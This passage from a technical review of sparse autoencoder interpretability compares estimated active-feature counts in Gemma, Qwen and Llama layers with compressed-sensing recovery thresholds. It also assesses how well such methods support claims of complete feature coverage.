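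### Can a correct L0 be detected?

If a wrong L0 mixes features together, the units' output directions should overlap more than necessary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore average the absolute cosine over all pairs of output directions and look for the L0 that minimizes this average. In the test with 11 active features, the minimum was at an L0 of 11. It was still close to the correct L0 when they represented the 50 features in only 40 dimensions.

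They then trained SAEs with 32,768 units on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. In both cases, the overlap rose steeply once L0 dropped below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks in which the classifier could use only a few units. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that L0 values below 100 are very common among public SAEs, and conclude that most SAEs are too sparse. All the recent releases in the table have L0 values of 160 or less, but they were trained on other models.

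The test is better at ruling out low L0 values than at finding the best one. For layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range above 200. In layer 12, the minimum was near 200 for SAEs that keep a fixed average number of units active, but between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. At an L0 of 750, some units seemed to become purer while others became more mixed, so there may be no single L0 that suits every unit.

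Even a correct L0 may differ from k. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 units for the 50 artificial features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most frequent features. If Gemma 2 2B has far more than 33,000 features, an L0 of 200 likewise includes only the features that fit in the dictionary, and k is higher. An SAE can also split one feature among several units, which would make k lower than L0. The figure of 200 is the best available estimate, but it describes only three layers of two small models at one level of detail.

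### Testing for sparsity directly

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, tested whether activations are sparse combinations of directions. They fitted dictionaries by sparse optimisation, without a trained encoder, and compared four measures of sparsity. One measure, the number of nonzero values, was too high on artificial data, as one would expect given that the lasso produces many small false values. Another, the final training loss, depends on the scale of the activations, so it can't be used to compare layers or models.

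The other two measures worked better. The average coefficient norm is

(average sum of the feature values) / (average largest feature value).

This equals the number of active features if all are equally strong, and counts weaker features as fractions. For the earlier example of a million features with values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, it gives 14.4. The normalized loss divides the whole training loss by λ times the average largest value. The two measures are equal if the reconstruction is perfect. Otherwise, the normalized loss is higher because it includes a penalty for whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

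On artificial data, both measures matched the true number of active features up to about 20 and then levelled off. They also clearly separated three sparse datasets from three non-sparse ones. Deng and colleagues then studied token embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before it takes context into account, in small models from the BERT, TinyStories and GPT families. In every model, the normalized loss was much lower than for random Gaussian vectors. It increased with embedding width, but more slowly than the width itself.

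Every layer of four small BERT models appeared sparse when tested on Wikipedia abstracts. The embeddings were generally the sparsest, the middle layers were less sparse, and the final layers became sparser again.

This is good evidence that activations have a structure that sparse dictionaries can exploit. It is much weaker evidence about k in a large model, because the measures can't distinguish 50 active features from 200. Deng and colleagues also warn that the measures may fail if features greatly outnumber dimensions, because sparse combinations then look almost Gaussian. The measures may therefore be least reliable in the layers where superposition matters most.

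### The effective number of features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate how many features a layer uses across a whole dataset. Their number therefore bears on m, the total number of features, and not on k. They train an SAE, add up each unit's values over the dataset, and divide by the total for all units to get that unit's share, pᵢ. The effective number of features is

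F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

F is n if n units have equal shares and the rest have none, and it is lower if those shares are unequal. In toy models, the estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with the known answer. In Pythia-70M, the estimate was highest in the early blocks of neurons and then declined.

The estimate depends on the SAE. F can't exceed the number of units, and Bereska and colleagues found that it stabilizes as dictionaries grow only if the sparsity penalty is suitable. They also chose a simple SAE design, accepting somewhat worse reconstruction, and expect better SAEs to give more accurate values.

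F also gives rare features very little weight. If a layer has a million features and the nth has 1/n of the first one's total activity, F is about 11,000, or roughly 1% of the true number. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the minimum number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, based on Shannon's source coding theorem. But that theorem is about bits, and reading a million independent features exactly with a linear map takes a million dimensions, even if most of the features are very rare. F is better understood as a measure of how evenly activity is spread over the SAE's units.

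### Units that are active on many tokens

The average frequency of a unit equals L0 divided by the number of units, both of which the trainer chooses. With an L0 of 100 and 65,536 units, the average unit is active on one token in 655. McDougall and colleagues measured the spread around the average, which is more informative, on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. They found that most units were rarely active, with a long tail of more frequent ones.

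Many SAEs also have units active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a unit dense if it is active on more than 10%. To test whether dense units are artefacts of training, they removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense units from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense units. Removing the subspace of an equal number of non-dense units had much less effect, and longer training did not eliminate dense units. The layer therefore seems to contain signals that are present on a large share of tokens.

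Dense units, particularly those active on more than 30% of tokens, tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. SAE unit activations can't be negative, so a quantity that can have either sign needs two units to represent it. Such a pair counts as two units in the dictionary but may represent a single feature.

Sun and colleagues identified what some of the dense units do. Some track the position of a token within its sentence, paragraph or text, and others depend on its part of speech. In layer 25, some make next tokens that begin with a particular letter more likely, and the activity of one pair closely tracks the uncertainty of the model's next-token prediction. Sun and colleagues also describe a group of units aligned with directions that have little direct effect on which token comes next. This group makes up about 0.4% of the SAE's units but 40% of its dense ones,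 and three quarters of its units are dense. If the SAE has 16,384 units, these percentages imply about 120 dense units, which would add at least 12 to its L0.

Another group of units may have no fixed meaning. In one text, a pair of units seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues amplified such units and asked a language model which unit of the pair the output matched. For the 11 pairs with the strongest effects, the answer was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the model saw examples from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. If a feature is defined as one property of the input, a direction whose meaning depends on context is not a feature.

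*Gemma Scope 2* has no units active on more than 10% of tokens, because McDougall and colleagues added a strong penalty on frequently active units. Gemma 3 could still contain dense signals, which its SAEs would have to divide among rarer units or leave unexplained.

### The unexplained residual

OpenAI's 2024 work found that reconstruction error falls as SAEs get more units, and that a power law plus a constant fits this decline best. If this trend continues, some error will remain however many units an SAE has. Engels and colleagues examined this residual, which they call "dark matter", in public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

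On tokens not used for fitting, a linear map from the activations x explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, x − x̂, depending on the SAE. A linear probe predicted the error's squared length better, explaining between 70% and 95% of its variation from token to token.

Some of the residual should be linearly predictable from the activations x. Suppose that the residual is unrelated to the rest of x, that both are spread evenly over all dimensions, and that the residual makes up 20% of the variance of x. The best linear prediction of the residual is then 0.2x, which explains 20% of the residual's variance. This prediction is parallel to x, but the predictions of Engels and colleagues had a cosine of only about 0.5 with x, so the SAEs must reconstruct some directions worse than others.

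Engels and colleagues call the predictable part of the error linear and the rest nonlinear. In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, the linear part shrank as dictionaries grew with L0 held fixed, but the nonlinear part remained a roughly constant share of the activations' variance. The nonlinear share fell somewhat in other layers, though there were fewer SAEs to compare. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

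They suggest that the linear part contains the features that larger dictionaries go on to learn, while the nonlinear part is mostly something else. To check this, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its units scored about five percentage points lower on interpretability. Both differences are in the predicted direction but are too small to show that the two parts differ in kind.

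A more powerful encoder didn't remove the residual either. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, an iterative method that selects units for each input separately. With the same number of active units, total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5% and the nonlinear part hardly changed. For these dictionaries, the single-pass encoder therefore causes only a small part of the residual.

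The nonlinear part of the error got smaller when L0 was higher, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a measurement of noise. An SAE with an L0 of 60 has to leave features out if many more than 60 are active, and adding units to its dictionary doesn't raise that limit. Some of the constant residual may therefore come from the chosen L0. The model also uses what is in the residual. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

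## Whether language models lie inside the recoverable range

According to published estimates, most language model layers have few enough active features for sparse optimisation to recover them, but often too many for a single-pass decoder to read without error. Very narrow layers can exceed both limits. These conclusions depend on accurate estimates of the number of features, m, and the number active, k. Both estimates come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which return a sparse description of any data, including random noise.

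### Four layers on the phase diagram

In layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE with 32,768 units worked best with an L0 of about 200. Suppose that the layer has exactly 32,768 features, with known random directions, and that 200 are active at a time. The layer is 2,304 wide, so

δ = 2,304/32,768 = 0.070 and ρ = 200/2,304 = 0.087.

The formulas from earlier sections then give three limits on the number of active features:

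- **Single pass.** The condition is 2k(√ln(m − k) + √ln k)² < d. The left side is about 2,290 for k = 43 and 2,350 for k = 44, so the limit is 43.
- **Exact support with the lasso.** The condition is 2k ln(m − k) + k + 1 < d. The left side is 2,289 for k = 105 and 2,311 for k = 106, so the limit is 105.
- **Sparse optimisation.** Solving M(k/m) = δ gives k = 391, with τ = 1.89. Each active feature needs 1 + τ² = 4.56 dimensions, or 1,784 in total, and the inactive features need the other 520.

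The same calculation for three other models gives:

| Model | Units | L0 | δ | ρ | Single pass | Exact support | Sparse optimisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32,768 | 200 | 0.070 | 0.087 | 43 | 105 | 391 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65,536 | 100 | 0.063 | 0.024 | 70 | 176 | 672 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 million | 150 | 0.0054 | 0.028 | 79 | 187 | 512 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 1 million | 150 | 0.00064 | 0.23 | 11 | 22 | 44 |

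The last column allows features of either sign. If they cannot be negative, the limits are 10% to 25% higher, which changes none of the comparisons below.

In the first three rows, L0 is above the single-pass limit and below the limit for sparse optimisation. This depends partly on which SAE represents the model. Qwen3-8B also has SAEs with an L0 of 50, and Gemma 3 27B has some with L0s of 10 and 50. These values are all below the single-pass limit.

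Gemma 3 270M is the exception because it is only 640 dimensions wide. An L0 of 150 is more than three times what sparse optimisation could recover at that width. A smaller dictionary of 16,000 units raises the limit only to about 93. Unless far fewer than 150 features are active in this model, sparse optimisation could not recover their exact values, even if the feature directions were known.

### What it costs to exceed the single-pass limit

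A layer over the single-pass limit can still be mostly readable, as the running example showed. The layers from Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 27B are both over the limit, but a single pass misses only 0.3% and 3% of their active features. It misses 44% in Gemma 2 2B and 98% in Gemma 3 270M. These figures use the running example's assumptions and cutoff, which allow one false alarm for every ten real occurrences.

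Vompa's guarantee, with an error tolerance of 1/2 and a 1% chance of failure, covers at most 18 active features in Gemma 2 2B. An L0 of 200 is eleven times that, but the guarantee is only a sufficient condition, so features may still be recoverable in layers that exceed the limit.

Existing experiments can test the single-pass limit, since extra decoding rounds should help above it and be unnecessary below it. Vompa's SAEs for CLIP and Qwen3-4B each kept 32 active units. Given their widths and dictionary sizes, that is above the single-pass limit of about 18 for CLIP and below the limit of about 50 for Qwen3-4B. This fits the earlier finding that correction rounds improved reconstruction on CLIP but not on Qwen3-4B.

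However, two models are a small sample, and the value of 32 was chosen rather than measured. Matching pursuit also did better than the single pass on Qwen3-4B, so the single pass missed something even below its supposed limit.

### Changing the unknown quantities

Nobody knows the true m or k for any of these layers, so the next table shows how wrong the SAE figures would have to be to change the result. It compares multiples of L0 with the limit for sparse optimisation, first with the listed number of features and then with a thousand times as many.

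| Model | L0 | 3 × L0 | 10 × L0 | Limit with m as listed | Limit with 1,000 × m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 200 | 600 | 2,000 | 391 | 124 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 672 | 217 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 150 | 450 | 1,500 | 512 | 228 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 150 | 450 | 1,500 | 44 | 23 |

Increasing the number of features, m, a thousandfold moves only Gemma 2 2B over the limit. Gemma crosses it at about 750,000 features, or 23 times the size of the SAE. Qwen3-8B, with 100 active features, would stay below the limit even with a trillion features.

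Errors in k matter more. If the true number of active features is three times L0, Gemma 2 2B exceeds the limit for sparse optimisation, while Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 27B stay below it but exceed their limits for exact support. At ten times L0, every layer in the table exceeds the sparse optimisation limit. Errors in k and m would probably occur together, since a dictionary that is missing most features will undercount the active ones. Tripling k and multiplying m by a thousand puts all four layers over the limit.

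One point per model also hides differences between layers. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that SAE reconstructions in the first two layers preserved most of the model's performance. Reconstructions in the next few layers preserved much less, and those in later layers gradually preserved more. All the SAEs had the same target L0, so one possible reason is that the number of active features varies from layer to layer.

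The unexplained residual is the remaining unknown. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 units on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Their standard SAE explained 85% of the variance with an L0 of 160. If the residual in layer 5 is also 15% and is all noise spread evenly over the dimensions, the single-pass limit falls from 43 to 37.

The limit for sparse optimisation stays at 391, but recovery below it becomes less accurate. With 200 active features, noise and interference together have up to 2.4 times the variance of the noise alone. The cutoff is then about 0.4 times a typical active value, and the lasso assigns nonzero values to roughly 1,160 inactive features. If the residual is treated as noise, every layer therefore stays on the same side of the sparse-optimisation limit, but the exact set of active features can't be recovered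 for Gemma 2 2B. If the residual instead consists of features that the SAE missed, those features count towards k, and the table above applies.

### How sparse a fit to noise looks

Using an SAE's L0 to place a layer relative to the threshold is circular, because whoever trains the SAE sets its L0. The SAE would have the chosen L0 even if the layer were far over the threshold.

It could also reconstruct the activations fairly well. Suppose we approximate a vector of independent normal entries, which has no features, using a dictionary of random directions. We choose the directions with the largest inner products with the vector and fit their values by least squares. With the dimensions of the Gemma 2 2B example, 200 out of 32,768 random directions account for about 43% of the vector's squared length. With those of Gemma 3 270M, 150 out of a million account for about 82%. Good reconstruction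 in a layer as narrow as Gemma 3 270M's is therefore almost no evidence that its activations are sparse.

Korznikov and colleagues show that explained variance can be a misleading measure of feature recovery. They generated data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, which is over the limit for sparse optimisation (14 to 16, depending on whether values are constrained to be non-negative). They gave their SAEs the correct number of units and the correct L0. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. The calculation for pure noise gives 68% at these dimensions, so random directions could score as well on data with no structure.

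The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the feature directions in the same test, even though the load was about six times the single-pass limit. Learning a direction pools evidence from many inputs, so it can succeed even if no single input can be decoded exactly. The result is also evidence that a weak encoder doesn't always ruin the dictionary. When some features were much rarer than others, as they probably are in language, TopK found 43% of the features. The other designs found 7% to 9%, nearly all among the most common.

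On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions that they partly held at random values. A version whose directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting vectors explained about 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the unrestricted SAE. This is weak evidence that directions hardly matter, because the restriction is loose. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a perpendicular feature direction. Two random directions in this layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the restricted version could still learn directions much closer to the features than chance would give.

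### Telling sparse activations from dense ones

Some tests are better than reconstruction, but they work best far from the threshold. Deng and colleagues compared sparse artificial data with three alternatives: Gaussian vectors, vectors with heavy-tailed lengths, and vectors whose entries had equal magnitude and random signs. Their measures separated the groups in 256 dimensions. In 64 dimensions, they separated sparse data with 5 or 10 active features, but not reliably with 20. The sparse optimisation limit for that dataset, which had 256 features, is 17 active features if values can have either sign and 23 if they are non-negative, so the test began to fail at about the same load as recovery does.

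In layers with many features per dimension, such tests can fail much earlier. If features are independent and have values 0 or 1, the readings have an excess kurtosis of only about δ/ρ, even along the correct direction for a feature. (Excess kurtosis measures how much heavier a distribution's tails are than those of a normal distribution, for which it is zero.) In the running example, with d = 4,096 and a million features, the excess kurtosis is 0.045 at the threshold of 373 active features. Activations can therefore look almost perfectly Gaussian while sparse optimisation can still decode them, so looking Gaussian doesn't prove that a layer is overloaded.

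In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, reconstruction and automated interpretability scores were similar to those for the trained models. When they fed a trained model Gaussian noise in place of its token embeddings, the explained variance was often far lower, and the interpretability scores fell to about chance.

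SAEs fit activations from text better than activations from noise. This is weaker evidence for learned sparse features than it seems, because the random networks also processed real text. Any given word is rare, so the input is already sparse in a sense, and a random network may preserve that sparsity or add to it. In a toy experiment, Heap and colleagues found that even Gaussian inputs became easier to fit sparsely after passing through a small random network.

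Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated trained from random models, which was how widely each SAE unit's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models, units mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. This is good evidence that training adds something, but it does not measure how many features are active at once.

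### Placements in the literature

Published comparisons with the threshold also lack an independently measured k. Klindt and colleagues plotted the boundary d = k log(m/k) using the real widths of the word embedding model word2vec, CLIP and the 6.7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, but without measured values of m or k. The curves show which combinations of m and k would be recoverable, but not where any of the three models lies.

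They also left out the constant in the formula, which makes the boundary too high. For a width of 4,096 and a million features, the formula gives a limit of 545 active features, whereas the sharp threshold is 373. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that a constant of 2 fitted their simulations, which lowers the limit to 246. Depending on the constant, the formula can therefore be wrong by tens of percent in either direction, which is enough to misclassify a layer near the boundary but not one with 100 active features.

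Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) used the same formula to label regimes in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*. They showed that superposition lowers scores on measures of how similar two networks' activations are. If two networks store identical features along unrelated random directions, common measures give a score of only about δ.

Their plots mark the region above k ln(m/k) dimensions as the compressed sensing regime, where k of m features are active, but the plots all come from simulations with 1,000 features. With 10 active features, the marked region starts at 46 dimensions, while basis pursuit needs about 61 if features can be positive or negative.

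The study also includes real activations from the vision models DINO and CLIP. For most pairs of models and layers, one model's SAE units predicted the other's activations better than its raw activations did. Liu and colleagues take this as consistent with superposition. But they trained the SAEs jointly, so that each model's units had to reconstruct both models' activations, which directly rewarded the cross-model prediction they measured. They also did not estimate k for either model, so the result doesn't show where the models fall on the phase diagram.

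### Tests with known features

Researchers could avoid this circularity by planting features whose directions and active tokens they know. For example, they could pick 1,000 random directions and add each one to the real activations of a random 1% of tokens, giving each token about ten extra active features. They could then test whether a decoder recovers the planted features without access to this information. Repeating the test with more planted features per token until recovery failed would show how many extra active features the layer could hold before they became unrecoverable.

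If 200 features are already active in Gemma 2 2B, the theory predicts that sparse optimisation with the right dictionary should tolerate about 190 more. If 600 are already active, exact recovery should fail before any are added. In practice the decoder would also have to learn the dictionary, so an early failure could be due to the learning method. Success would be easier to interpret, although planted features that occur at random may be easier to find than natural ones, which occur together and often overlap.

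Most existing benchmarks with known features use entirely artificial activations. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides more than 16,000 features, a few common and many rare, some of which are correlated or arranged in hierarchies. According to the paper, performance on this benchmark carries over to SAEs for real language models.

The two main scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) measure how closely the SAE's directions match the true ones and how well each unit's active inputs match those of its closest feature. A planted-feature test would need both, because an SAE can learn the right direction and still activate it on the wrong tokens.

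In simulations from *Complete or Sparse* (2026), small networks learned to classify data that depended on sparse features. Features found by dictionary learning on their activations had a correlation of about 0.86 with the true features when one feature was active at a time, but the method did notably worse as more became active.

Board games provide known features in a trained network, because the state of the board is known at every move, so an SAE need not be scored by its own assumptions. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Adam Karvonen and co-authors, in which SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained chess-playing transformers than from ones with random weights. But as Heap and colleagues point out, useful chess concepts are not necessarily rare as words are, so a chess model may have a quite different load from a language model.

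## What the thresholds imply for claims of complete interpretation

A coverage claim is a claim that an interpretability method has found all, or a stated share, of the features a model represents. Nobody has good evidence that a method has found a high share of the features in any large language model. The recovery thresholds are one reason, but rare features are probably a bigger obstacle, as is the lack of a way to check that the features in a dictionary are the ones the model represents.

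### Variance, features and behaviour

"We have explained 95% of this layer" can mean that a dictionary reconstructs 95% of the variance in the layer's activations, contains 95% of its features, or accounts for 95% of the model's behaviour. These percentages can be very different for the same dictionary.

Suppose a layer has 100,000 independent features, with directions of length 1 and a value of 1 when active. A thousand of them are common, each active on 1% of tokens. The other 99,000 are each active on one token in 200,000. A feature active on a fraction p of tokens adds p(1 − p) to the total variance, so the common features together add 9.9 and the rare ones 0.5. A method that finds only the common features, and recovers their values exactly, therefore explains 95% of the variance with 1% of the features. Yet about 39% of tokens have at least one active feature that the method missed.

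In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, SAEs explained 71% of the variance but found only 9% of the features.

Researchers usually measure the share of behaviour by replacing the activations with the reconstruction and seeing how much worse the model predicts text. OpenAI reported in 2024 that doing this reduced GPT-4's performance to about that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. This measure is closer to what matters than variance is, but it is still an average, so a rare behaviour could vanish from the reconstruction unnoticed. If a behaviour occurs on one token in a million and the reconstruction destroys it, raising the loss on those tokens by 5, the average loss rises by 0.000005. In Vompa's test on Qwen3-4B, the single-pass reconstruction raised the average loss by 0.100, which is 20,000 times as much.

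### The argument from a complete list

Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Behavioural tests cover only the inputs someone tries. With a list of all the model's features, researchers could make statements about every feature, including features for dangers nobody had thought to test for.

They did not expect the list to lack a feature for deception. A model that represents the world well has to represent deception too, if only to follow the plot of a novel. The conclusion they hoped for was narrower, that none of the deception features takes part in certain circuits (groups of connected features that carry out a computation). Spelled out, the argument needs at least five premises:

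1. The activations are sparse sums of feature directions.
2. The number of active features is below the threshold of the decoder used.
3. The dictionary contains the model's own feature directions.
4. Rare features occurred often enough in the data for the method to learn them.
5. The unexplained residual contains nothing that matters for the behaviour.

If all five are true, every relevant feature is on the list, and researchers can check the circuits one by one. They also have to know what each feature means. If automated labelling were right 99% of the time, a dictionary with a million units would still have 10,000 wrong labels.

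A model without superposition would avoid most of the difficulty. Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy models by penalising large activations, but this raised the loss. They expected the increase to be large in a language model with a fixed number of neurons. They thought it might be smaller in mixture-of-experts models, which can have many more neurons because they run only a few blocks of them on each token.

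### Clean neurons and crowded layers

Direct tests of sparsity support the first premise reasonably well, and the main known exceptions are circles and dense signals. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, poses a more radical challenge. Cammarata helped find the circuit that first suggested superposition, in which the image model InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now argues that this was a misreading, because nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons.

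Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements but the same size and data. In the last layer, 99% to 100% of the new version's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none of the original's. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things.

For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. This coverage figure has an advantage over the others because anyone can count the neurons. Its weakness is the count of how many are understood. Cammarata says the figure depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing, and that the audits are preliminary.

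Even if each neuron stood for its own feature, there would still be superposition in the sense that matters for the thresholds. Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons in each of 64 layers, or about 1.6 million in all, and they all write to a residual stream with 5,120 dimensions. The stream would have to carry far more features than it has dimensions, so their directions would have to overlap. The third premise would change, because the model's weights would supply a candidate dictionary, so nobody would have to learn one from activations.

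### Having the list and using it

Elhage and colleagues treat listing the features as equivalent to decoding the activations, because someone who knows the feature directions can recover the values by compressed sensing. This equivalence holds only when few enough features are active. In the running example, a perfect list of a million directions is enough to decode up to 373 active features by sparse optimisation, but only 62 with a single pass. Most layers with published estimates seem to fall between the two limits, so a claim that relies on an SAE's single-pass encoder is weaker than the same claim based on sparse optimisation.

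A method can learn the feature directions in a layer even when the layer is too crowded to decode, as one of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs did on artificial data. The second premise therefore matters less for listing the features than for identifying which are active on a given input.

A claim that something never happens is harder to support, because it covers every input. The limits of 373 and 62 hold for almost every pattern of active features, but a claim about every input requires the worst-case limits, which are below 153 instead of 373 and about 6 instead of 62.

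Circuits have the same problem. With a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, every feature overlaps slightly with the direction that a circuit reads, so saying that a feature "takes no part in the circuit" can only mean that its connection is weaker than some cutoff. Many weak connections can add up. In the earlier example, 100 features with overlaps of about 0.06 together produced a reading of 6, six times the reading from a real feature.

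The best reply is that people control a model's feature values only through the text it reads, and there may be no text that activates those 100 features together. This is plausible for ordinary users but less reassuring if someone is searching for such a text, and nobody has shown that none exists.

### Is the dictionary the model's own?

If SAEs found the model's own features, training one twice should give the same features. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose compared SAEs with 131,000 units, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B and the same data but with different random starting values. The SAEs shared only 30% of their features. TopK SAEs had less overlap than ReLU SAEs with an ℓ1 penalty.

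A defender can answer that both lists may be correct but incomplete. If two SAEs each found a random 131,000 of the true features and shared 30% of them, the layer would have about 131,000/0.3, or 437,000, features. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The estimate would be too low if features that occur often are easier to find, because both SAEs would tend to find the same ones. One could test the defender's answer by training many more SAEs and checking whether the number of distinct features levels off.

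But this defence contradicts the coverage claim, because it implies that each SAE found at most 30% of the features. If the defence is wrong, many of the units are not features of the model. Agreement between two SAEs would not show that their units are features either, because SAEs with the same unsuitable L0 can learn the same mixed directions.

SAEs of different sizes also learn different units. Patrick Leask and co-authors showed in 2025 that adding some units from a larger SAE to a smaller one improved the reconstruction, so the smaller one had missed something. The larger SAE's units were not basic elements either, since another SAE trained on their output directions split an "Einstein" unit into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

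Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, see such splitting as a matter of resolution. In their example, a coarse "scientist" unit splits into units for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer as the dictionary grows. Each dictionary could then be a fair description at its own scale. If so, the share of features found is meaningful only at a specified scale.

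High scores on standard metrics are poor evidence that a dictionary is right. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with baselines whose directions or activity patterns they held at or near random values. The baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for trained SAEs, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 on classification from a few units. On editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, slightly above the 0.72 of trained SAEs. Some of the baselines could still learn a good deal, so these results do not prove that trained dictionaries are close to random.

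*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a 2009 neuroscience demonstration. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions, because they had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. Searching a large dictionary carries the same risk. If each of a million units has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching a concept by accident, about a thousand will match. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives, such as a network with random weights.

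### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. The scale separates recovering a feature from identifying it, from substitution and from causal explanation. Applied to the kinds of evidence discussed so far, it gives roughly this:

| Result | What it supports |
| --- | --- |
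| A probe predicts a named property | The activations contain the property (near the bottom of the scale) |
| A description predicts when a unit is active | The unit tracks something describable, which the model may not use |
| A learned direction matches a known one | Identification, but only where the true features are known |
| The model still works on the reconstruction | The dictionary as a whole can replace the activations on typical text |
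| Changing a feature changes behaviour as predicted | A causal role for that feature (near the top) |

There are many results of the first two kinds for SAEs trained on language models, but results of the third kind come almost entirely from artificial data. Disagreement between seeds and comparisons with random baselines mainly weaken claims of identification, and do not invalidate a successful probe or intervention.

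All six levels concern a given feature, so someone could have the strongest possible evidence for each of a million features and still not know whether the model has others. Showing coverage requires a separate kind of evidence, about what a method misses.

### Features that occur once in a billion tokens

Many of the missing features are probably rare. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including some of the paper's authors, who presumably appear far less often than once in a million tokens.

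If an SAE trains on 8 billion tokens, a feature active on one token in a billion will occur about 8 times. Even if someone could mark all 8 occurrences, averaging their activations after subtracting the layer's overall mean would recover the feature's direction poorly. The average would contain that direction, with length 1, plus a remainder from the about 100 other features active on each token. If the features have random directions, averaging n tokens reduces the squared length of the remainder to 100/n. The cosine between the average and the true direction is then about 1/√(1 + 100/n), which is only 0.27 for n = 8.

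| Feature occurs once in | Expected occurrences | Cosine with true direction | Units needed by the 2024 rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million tokens | 8,000 | 0.99 | 1 million |
| 10 million tokens | 800 | 0.94 | 10 million |
| 100 million tokens | 80 | 0.67 | 100 million |
| 1 billion tokens | 8 | 0.27 | 1 billion |

An SAE has a harder task because its training data doesn't label where each feature occurs. In a small test by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, dictionary learning recovered features almost perfectly once each had occurred about 100 times. A feature that occurs once per billion tokens would take about 100 billion tokens to occur that often.

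The last column comes from Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers checked which concepts, such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, had their own unit in three SAEs of different sizes. A concept had an even chance of having a unit when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of units in use. In the largest SAE, only about 12 million of the 34 million units were in use. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found units for only about 60% of them. They concluded that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working units. For a layer 4,096 wide, that dictionary would have 8 trillion weights, far more than most models one would want to study have.

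This rule describes one model and one kind of SAE, and later work supports it only indirectly. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test, every SAE design missed more than half of the features when some were much rarer than others. The public dictionaries released since then, such as those for Gemma 3, have at most about a million units, so by this rule they would usually miss a concept that appears in far fewer than one in a million tokens.

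Researchers can choose a sample in which a rare feature occurs more often. For example, a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens of web text may be common in chemistry papers. This works for features that someone has thought of, or whose subject area they can guess, but the complete list was meant to include the others too.

The second reply is that a rare concept may not need its own unit if common features can express it together, as those for "famous German scientist" might express "Einstein". This holds only if the model treats Einstein the same as Max Planck. If it doesn't, its activations must encode a difference that the list of features omits.

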